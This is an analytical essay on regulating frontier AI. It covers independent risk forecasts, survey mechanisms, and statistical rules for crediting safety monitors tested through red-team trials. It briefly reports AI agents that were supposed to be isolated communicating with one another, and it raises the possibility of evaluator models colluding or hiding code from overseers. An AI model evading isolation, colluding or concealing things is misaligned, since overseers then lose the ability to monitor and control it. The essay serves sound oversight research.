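A regulator that doubts a developer's estimate for a step that cannot be scored could ask for another estimate from someone who gains nothing from a low number. The NRC produces such estimates for reactors with its own models. For AI, Jason Abaluck would use AI forecasters that can read developers' records, while Cristian Trout would pay experts to answer a survey.

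### Forecasters with access to the developer's records

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters, which he calls evaluators. They could read, but not change, every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately forecast the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. The evaluators would also forecast "validation events" that happen often enough to test their accuracy, such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and minor security incidents.

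Abaluck wants every forecast to be specific enough to settle a bet, so each must state five things:

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public access to GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | People anywhere in the world |
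| Causal role of the AI model | The incident needed access to GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

GPT-7's causal role would be hard to settle, because investigators would have to judge whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. A similar problem makes it hard to say how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime.

The example gives the risk without the stronger safeguards. If an evaluator also forecast the risk with them, comparing the two forecasts would give an outsider's estimate of how much the safeguards help. But OpenAI would release GPT-7 either with or without the safeguards, so events could test only one forecast.

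Abaluck proposes that high forecasts trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in developing frontier models. Human auditors could then examine the developer, and work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. He leaves the exact threshold to later work, but says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action. A rule fixed in advance would combine the forecasts into one headline number, perhaps by taking the largest, which could hide a lot of risk. If five independent disasters each had a 3% chance, the headline number would be 3%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%.

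A pause would also interfere with the scoring. If a high forecast of risk stops a release, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Only forecasts low enough to allow a release could be scored, so an evaluator could exaggerate the risk without being caught.

### From validation events to disasters

Abaluck's evidence that AI can forecast comes from ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of real events. He found that the best language models of 2025 and 2026 were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

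The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI forecasters had probably reached parity with skilled humans. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable performance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

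Abaluck's scheme depends on harder questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested this about a year earlier. Alexander also writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year.

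Abaluck says evaluators must still show that, with inside information, they can beat public forecasts of release dates and benchmark scores. They must also show that they can predict events closer to a catastrophe, and that they can make both kinds of forecast better than superforecasters or prediction markets. For example, evaluators could forecast how much later models will speed up the training of larger neural networks, since such speed-ups would be a step towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made a small network train about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it train four times faster. Until AI forecasters have a proven record, Abaluck would supplement them with superforecasters.

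Passing these tests would show that an evaluator understands what AI models can do, but not that it knows how many people would attempt a biological attack or how often an attempt would kill a million people. As with a developer's precursor forecasts, the evaluator's score would be the same whatever it predicted about the disaster.

The direct evidence on whether short-term accuracy helps in judging long-term forecasts is discouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so it couldn't be used to tell whether the more worried participants were right. Another 134 questions are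 still open, and some will have answers in 2030.

Forecasts that are accurate on average can also be wrong where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

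### What removing the developer's stake leaves unsolved

An evaluator that pays no fees and needs no approval has no reason to distort the scored or unscored numbers. Using one is an improvement, but it adds no evidence about steps that nobody has observed.

The developer also still controls the records. Abaluck would audit them for completeness and punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and prosecution. He thinks regulators probably can't entirely prevent AI models from hiding code from the evaluators. A developer could also avoid unfavorable evidence by not running the test that might produce it. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms, so even full access to Boeing's files would not have shown how crews coped with them.

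The evaluators may not be fully independent either, because the agency would build them on frontier models, which the regulated companies make. Abaluck would use models from several sources and keep the choice secret from developers, partly so that the models can't collude. An existing dashboard shows how narrow the choice may be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes one that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The models have no inside access. In September they gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity:

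| Period | Median of the four AI models |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% |

The 12-month figure is one-thousandth of the 10% in Abaluck's example, even though it includes catastrophes short of extinction. For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If a regulator set a threshold of 5% for that date, whether development stopped could depend on which model the regulator used.

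To protect trade secrets, Abaluck would run the evaluators on secure computers without outside connections. The evaluators would release only their probabilities and give the regulator sealed explanations. This makes sense for security, but outside specialists could not challenge the assumptions behind a forecast.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In Trout's indemnity programme, the fee for each large training run would depend on the probabilities given by surveyed experts and developers, and on a government agency's estimate of how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Lehmann (2024) traces to a 2004 paper by Drazen Prelec, would set the respondents' rewards.

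Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. A respondent $r$ who chooses answer $k$ gets the score

$$S_r=\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_{rj}}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of respondents who chose answer $j$, $y_{rj}$ is the share that respondent $r$ predicted, and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second penalises poor predictions, with a weight $\alpha$ that the organiser sets.

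Suppose 100 people must say whether the chance of a disaster next year is 1% or 0.1%. Forty choose 1% and predict an even split. Sixty choose 0.1% and predict that only 20% will choose 1%. With $\alpha=1$, they score as follows:

| Answer | Share who chose it | Mean prediction | Points for the answer | Points for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 29% | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
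| 0.1% | 60% | 66% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than people predicted. Answering honestly improves a person's expected score because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone whose estimate is 1% suspects that others have seen similar evidence, and so expects that answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

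The argument assumes that respondents start with the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. It also assumes that the panel is large enough that no single answer matters much, that respondents expect most of the others to be honest, and that respondents have nothing else to gain from their answers. Even then, the formula rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so the scores won't reveal a mistake that every expert makes.

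The Bayesian truth serum has some experimental support. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and people claimed to recognise fewer of these when their pay depended on their truth serum scores. But nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster in the way that people usually know whether they recognise a brand.

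### A handful of developers who want low fees

Trout acknowledges that developers would want to understate the risk and would expect each other to do the same. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and each developer pays a fee equal to that cost multiplied by the average surveyed probability. In the example above, the average is 0.46%, so the fee is $460 million. If one developer among the 100 respondents changes its answer from 1% to 0.1%, it saves about $9 million and loses about 0.43 points. The agency would have to pay it more than $21 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. The dramatically larger rewards Trout suggests could therefore deter one developer from understating the risk, but they would be expensive.

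Larger rewards would not help if the developers made up the whole panel. Suppose there are five developers, and two believe the probability is 1% while three believe it is 0.1%. If they answer honestly, each pays $460 million. If they all answer 0.1% and predict that everyone will, each pays $100 million and scores zero. With $\alpha=1$, the scores of any panel add up to zero, so the group gives up no rewards by lying, however large the payment per point.

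They may not need to discuss it, because each knows the others want lower fees. On a panel this small, the agency should leave out a respondent's own answer when counting how common that answer was. Otherwise a developer could make a surprising answer common just by giving it. But then a lone honest developer that answered 1% would get the worst possible score, because nobody else gave that answer.

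Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. Each developer would then gain nothing by lowering its estimate, and could raise its competitors' fees by breaking an agreement to keep estimates low. But this rule would reward exaggeration as well as honesty. The same few companies would also answer every year, which would give them time to learn to cooperate.

Making independent experts the great majority of respondents, as Trout also recommends, would help more. If only five of 100 respondents are developers, their lies can lower the fee in the example by at most $45 million, or about a tenth. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers.

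But a panel of outsiders may not learn what the developer knows. Suppose only the developer knows that its monitor misses half of all dangerous requests. It expects few other respondents to give a high estimate, so it has no reason to think that an honest answer will be surprisingly common. Trout's sample question also concerns any AI trained with a given amount of computing power, so the answers wouldn't provide a failure probability for a particular company's monitor or, by themselves, reward that company for improving it.

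### Predicting another group's median

Lehmann suggests that simpler mechanisms may be easier to test and use. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes one candidate for questions that nobody can resolve. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median.

In their experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, a few weeks ahead. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy under a Brier score, offered a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and told a third group that prizes would be random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against events,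 and both worked better than random prizes. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, scoring against events did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

These participants could look up recent prices and case counts, and they knew that the superforecasters could too. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have much less evidence to guide them to the same correct answer, so they might agree on a familiar number instead.

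Private information is a problem here too, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% but expects the other group's median to be 0.2% expects to score best by reporting 0.2%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that someone in the other group will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But if the information is in a developer's private files and each outsider has a 0.1% chance of learning it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 95%.

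Abaluck's evaluators would avoid this problem because they would all read the same records. Reciprocal scoring might suit them better than it would suit a panel of outsiders, although similar AI models could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

### How far informed outsiders differ

The largest regular survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, described it. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

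| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, the assumed pace of progress changes the estimate by a factor of about 12. The groups were closer on a milder event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

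Medians hide much larger disagreements between individuals. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. A regulator could raise or lower its estimate more than a hundredfold by choosing whom to ask.

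Differences in wording can also look like disagreement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey of 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm. A million deaths is far fewer than the death of 10% of humanity, which would be more than 800 million people.

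Those 18 estimates also don't determine the overall risk. If each is 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85% if the risks are independent, but only 10% if they always occur together. Outside experts, as well as developers, would have to say how the risks depend on one another.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Some critics would reject all of these estimates as a basis for regulation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good record. Car insurers, for example, have records of similar drivers, and scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones. A decomposed risk model also extrapolates from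 precursors, but no comparable theory connects a filter bypass to a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record shows skill at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that being 95% sure the better forecaster scores higher would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier score.

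Those figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same ones, much of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. About 1,000 of those would have to be about events with a true chance below 1%. That is still far more than an AI regulator could collect, so the objection holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings, but they do not accept that it solves this problem. More effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth about extinction, and the published medians from earlier tournaments are obvious numbers to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, which would be difficult to give if the evaluators' reasons were sealed.

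Their argument counts equally against a developer's claim that only 0.01% of attackers would succeed. They mainly worry about inflated estimates, and they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. Regulators of aircraft and reactors place much of that burden on the company. If a regulator did the same for AI, a developer's weak evidence would be a reason to withhold approval, even if outsiders were guessing too.

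Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the report that introduced the expert panel. Their position is therefore compatible with scoring Abaluck's validation events, but not with using the disaster forecasts to order a pause.

Forecasters reply that governments have to judge the risk anyway, and that calling it "negligible" only hides the number. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that forecasts could save a huge number of lives in expectation even if they added only a little information about the next one to five years.

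Stating numbers also exposes contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but also gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the power grid and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after such an attack. These answers are incoherent, because the last two imply a risk of at least one in 100,000. Coherence sets a lower limit above zero here only because the sceptic gave a conditional probability that no event has tested.

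Events before 2030 may do little to settle the larger disagreement. Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by then and would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. The institute expects the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

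## Rules that would limit a claimed safeguard effect

Even a regulator with outside estimates has to decide how low a failure rate to accept from a developer. Requiring coherent probabilities doesn't settle this, but the regulator could add four rules. It could give a safeguard only as much credit as tests support, require the developer to use the same failure rate for common and catastrophic cases, test a random selection of the developer's stated probabilities and score them against the results, and set the failure rate itself where nobody can run a test.

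### Credit for clean trials

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

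Under this rule, the regulator would raise any claimed failure rate that is below the bound. The developer in the earlier example claimed that only 0.01% of the attackers its monitor missed would complete an attack, because its AI model leaves out a crucial detail. Testers could stage attempts, and specialists could check whether the answers ever supply that detail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the trial counts in the last three rows of the table below, and the count in the first row follows from the same formula. The last column uses the other figures from the earlier example.

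| Trials without a failure | Completion rate credited | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

A developer could get around the rule by repeating a short test until the safeguard passes. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so 14 attempts give it an even chance of passing at least once. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator had offered to show that the software failed less than once in 1,000 demands by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. About 4,600 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

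Littlewood and Wright argue that if the software fails and the operator fixes the fault, the length of the next test should depend on when the failure came. The software would need to handle 5,635 further demands without a failure if it had failed on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 if it had failed on the last demand of the first test. An AI regulator could use the same rule if developers had to register every test in advance. But the calculation assumes that the fix doesn't introduce a serious new fault, and a developer that retrains its AI model can't take that for granted. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving each test result an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that changing any of them cancels the result. Nobody has yet tested whether that framework improves decisions.

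The rule can also reject good safeguards. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the rate being claimed. Other formulas can be much stricter. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound, and concedes that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. With no failures, that inequality would require about 150 million trials to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

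Cautious bounds can also lead to worse choices. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such bounds may backfire in later calculations, and recommend being candid instead of conservative. Suppose an old monitor missed 15 of 3,000 staged cases and a new one missed none of 300. The upper bounds on the miss rate are about 0.8% for the old monitor and 1% for the new one, so a developer seeking the most credit would keep the old monitor, although the new one is probably better. The regulator could avoid this by using the bound to limit credit and a best estimate to compare safeguards.

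### What counts as one trial

The $3/n$ bound holds only if every trial gives the safeguard a new chance to fail. Suppose a developer writes 300 disguised requests and produces 100 paraphrases of each. If the monitor always treats paraphrases alike, the 30,000 trials contain only 300 separate chances to fail, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Real results usually fall between these extremes. Kaur uses a standard correction for the effective number of trials,

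$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each family and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $m=100$, a $\rho$ of only 0.1 reduces 30,000 trials to about 2,750 and raises the bound to about 0.11%. Kaur describes the correction as a first approximation, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

Published results often omit the numbers a reader needs to check a claimed safeguard effect. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 test prompts. According to Kaur, the company had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore know the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer but not the share of answers that were harmful, which matters more for estimating what users receive.

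An expert who sends 100 requests, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial rather than 100. Real failures are also hard to count. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, which may count as one failure or many. A regulator would have to define what counts as one trial or one failure before the results come in, because a developer would prefer to count each passed test separately but group failures that share a cause.

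Expert attacks can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of weak safeguards but only 10% of strong ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. To justify the 90% figure, the team has to attack safeguards already known to be weak, and few laboratories publish such results.

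Tests of separate steps need similar care. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that fails all ten of its tests at each of the four steps of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no hidden cause links the steps. For example, if a leaked password gets an attacker through two steps in 10% of attacks, and the attacker otherwise passes neither, each step succeeds 10% of the time when tested separately. Both steps also succeed together 10% of the time, rather than the 1% that independence implies.

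### One failure rate for fraud and biological misuse

A regulator could also use the cases that are common enough to score. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 fraud attempts and find that the developer's monitor missed 80, or 8%. The developer claims that the same monitor misses only 0.1% of requests for help with biological weapons. If 50 such requests a year reach the monitor, it would miss one every 20 years at the claimed rate, but four a year at 8%.

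A developer can coherently state both rates, because they describe different events. A shared-parameter rule would require 8% for both unless the developer shows why they should differ. Without such a reason, the developer could state 0.1% for biological misuse only by stating 0.1% for fraud as well. With 80 misses in 1,000 fraud cases, that would add about 275 points to its logarithmic penalty. The rule thus ties the biological misuse rate, which nobody can score, to a rate that can be checked regularly against observed cases.

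The developer might have a good reason for a lower rate, since biological requests may use more distinctive language and it may have trained a separate classifier to find them. It could support the difference with staged biological requests, under the same limit on credit as before. About 36 clean trials would bring the rate just below 8%, about 300 would bring it to 1%, and about 3,000 to the claimed 0.1%. This burden seems reasonable, since a developer with a much better biological monitor should be able to show that it is better.

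The rule could also overstate how well the biological monitor works. Someone planning a biological attack may take more trouble to disguise a request than a fraudster does, so the true miss rate could be 20%. The 8% would then look like an official finding even though nobody had measured it. A developer could also build a filter that catches only fraud, reduce its fraud misses to 0.5%, and claim the same rate for biology. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the comparison cases itself and count only improvements to parts of the monitor that both kinds of request pass through.

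### Random tests and the price of understatement

Staged tests can turn some unscorable numbers into scorable ones. The regulator would pick a few of the developer's stated probabilities at random each year, have an independent team test them, and score the developer on the results. If the true rate is $q$ and the developer states $r$, its expected logarithmic penalty rises in each trial by

$$D=q\ln\frac{q}{r}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}.$$

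For a true rate of 1% and a stated rate of 0.01%, this is about 0.036. The expected Brier penalty rises by $(q-r)^2$, or about 0.0001, which is roughly 370 times smaller.

In peer grading, students mark one another's work, and a student can save effort by guessing a grade. To discourage this, a teaching assistant re-marks some of the work, and the student's reward depends on whether the two grades agree. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that the lowest chance of a check that is enough to prevent guessing equals the effort honest grading takes, divided by the reward a checked student gains by it.

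For a developer, the cost of honesty is the benefit it gives up by not understating. Suppose each percentage point off the stated rate is worth $10 million, so that stating 0.01% instead of 1% gains $9.9 million. A test has 1,000 trials, and the regulator charges $1 million per point. The expected extra penalty in a year with a test is then about $36 million, and the minimum chance of a test is

$$\frac{9.9}{1{,}000\times 0.0362\times 1}\approx 27\%.$$

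With the Brier rule at the same price, the expected extra penalty would be only about $98,000, so even a test every year would not be enough.

But a 27% chance of a test makes only this particular lie unprofitable, and a smaller one would still pay. Let $g$ be the gain per unit of probability ($1 billion here), $N$ the expected number of trials a year, and $k$ the charge per point. For small rates, the developer's most profitable report is approximately

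$$r=\frac{q}{1+g/(Nk)}.$$

At a 27% chance of a test, $N$ is about 273 and the developer's best report is 0.21%. The developer gains $7.9 million by reporting this lower figure and loses about $2.1 million in expected penalties. To keep the report within 10% of the true value, $Nk$ must be nine times $g$. The regulator could achieve this by running a 1,000-trial test every year and charging $9 million per point, or by running 9,000 trials a year at $1 million per point. Automated tests of a monitor could reach 9,000 trials fairly cheaply, but tests that need human attackers probably could not.

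Charges this high would also punish honest developers for ordinary misses. A developer that correctly states 1% would expect to lose about 56 points over 1,000 trials. To reduce this loss, the regulator can subtract the penalty for the single forecast that would have scored best in hindsight. That amount depends on the results and not on the developer's report, so subtracting it leaves the incentive unchanged. The honest developer's expected loss then falls to about half a point, which a fixed rebate could cover.

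The regulator could save work by checking suspiciously good numbers more often than others. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a peer-grading system whose checks instructors can adapt to target high grades. In one example from *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019), three students mark each assignment, and letting the chance of a check depend on the reported grade cuts the share of assignments that the teaching assistant must mark from 50% to 18%. An AI regulator might similarly test a claimed 0.01% every year and a claimed 1% every fourth year.

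Gao and colleagues also found that schemes that only check students' grades against trusted ones need no more checks than schemes that also reward students for agreeing with each other. Students can agree by looking at something easy, such as an essay's length. Expert panels on AI risk have the same weakness. This favours spending money on tests rather than on larger rewards for agreement, at least for the steps that someone can test.

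Checking does not deter lying if the penalty is too small. If the law capped the developer's penalty at $5 million a year, even certain detection would not deter a lie worth $9.9 million to the developer. The tests also have to be independent of the developer. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it, and the paper suggests assigning evaluators at random. Testers would have to hide staged requests among real ones so that neither the staff nor the AI system could prepare for them. Once tests constrain the later numbers, the developer would be tempted to misstate the precursor rates instead, so the regulator has to keep scoring those too.

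### Numbers that the regulator sets

Nobody can run an ethical experiment to find what share of completed biological attacks would be catastrophic. The regulator could set a default or minimum value for such steps, as the Basel rules do for some of banks' loss estimates. In the earlier example, attackers complete 0.2 attacks a year. If the developer says that 0.1% of these would be catastrophic, its estimate is one catastrophe in 5,000 years. If the regulator requires 5%, the estimate is one in 100 years.

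A minimum could also apply to the failure rate credited to a combination of safeguards. Four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once 0.01% of the time if they were independent. The regulator could refuse to credit any untested combination with a joint failure rate below 1%. The developer would get no credit for the third and fourth safeguards until it tested all four together. About 3,000 trials without a joint failure would let it claim a rate of 0.1%.

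A default is unreliable when the evidence behind it is weak. The FAA's four-second reaction time for pilots was a kind of default, and it was poorly supported. Because every manufacturer could use the same figure, the error extended beyond one company. An AI regulator should publish its reasons for each default and revise it when new evidence arrives.

The main objection to minimums is that they remove the reward for better safeguards. Suppose again that each percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer. Reducing a true failure rate from 1% to 0.1% is then worth $9 million without a minimum, but nothing with a minimum of 1%. A developer that could make this improvement for $4 million would have no financial reason to do so under the minimum.

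This is a good argument against fixed minimums for steps that can be tested, where the developer should be able to justify a lower number with evidence. It is weaker for steps that can't be tested, because there a developer can get the $9 million just by writing a lower number, and a fixed minimum mostly removes a reward for optimism. Some real improvements will still go uncredited. The regulator could give partial credit when specialists agree that a design change must reduce the risk, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, but the size of that credit would again depend on judgement.

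### A warning sign for each claim

A regulator also needs to know when a number it has accepted stops being true. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer must treat the claim as false and investigate.

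*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. The standard doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. This rule matters even more for AI catastrophes, because the lagging indicator would be the catastrophe itself.

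To test a claim that a monitor misses at most 1% of dangerous requests, a developer could stage 300 such requests a month and treat eight or more misses as a warning. If the true miss rate is 1%, a false alarm will occur about once every seven years. If the rate has risen to 4%, a warning will occur in about nine months out of ten. At 2%, it will occur in only about one month in four, so a moderate decline in the monitor's performance could go unnoticed for some time.

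Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. They propose further indicators to check the first ones, including one that would record every serious accident that came without warning from any lower-level indicator. For AI, the equivalent might be a successful attack that happened in a month when all the staged tests went well, and that investigators traced to the developer's model. Such an event would show that the tests were measuring the wrong thing.

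Assumptions need the same treatment as failure rates. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each parameter and the level of confidence in it, and reviewing the parameter after events such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For instance, a developer that assumes a monitor performs equally well on fraud and biology would need to review that assumption whenever it retrained the monitor on one of them.

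### Tests that differ from real attacks

All evidence from staged trials depends on how closely the trials resemble real attacks. Kaur shows mathematically that without some assumption linking the two, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise state that their calculations need such an assumption and that the tests don't check it.

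Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 requests from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. However, nearly all real users are harmless, so the comparison doesn't show how far the prompts are from real attacks. No large public collection of such attacks exists, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

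Paying testers for each success, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, makes them try harder, but they may still not think of every method attackers will use. Suppose 2% of attackers use a method that no tester tried and the monitor always misses it. The true miss rate is then at least 2%, even if the monitor missed nothing in 30,000 trials, which would seem to support a rate no higher than 0.01%.

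A regulator could allow for this by adding a term for untested methods. If a share $c$ of attacks may be unlike anything in the test, and the safeguard might fail against all of them, the credited failure rate becomes

$$c+(1-c)\,\frac{3}{n}.$$

With $c=1\%$, the credited rate is about 2% after 300 clean trials, 1.1% after 3,000 and 1.01% after 30,000. The last 27,000 trials lower the rate by only 0.09 percentage points. A developer that instead widened its tests until $c$ was 0.2% would get a rate of 0.3% after 3,000 trials.

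The value of $c$ would be uncertain. Investigators could sort the attacks they discover into those that resemble earlier tests and those that don't, but the attacks they never discover are probably more unusual. The regulator might therefore have to set a minimum for $c$. Developers would still have a reason to look for new attack methods, as long as the minimum was well below the share of unfamiliar attacks investigators were finding.
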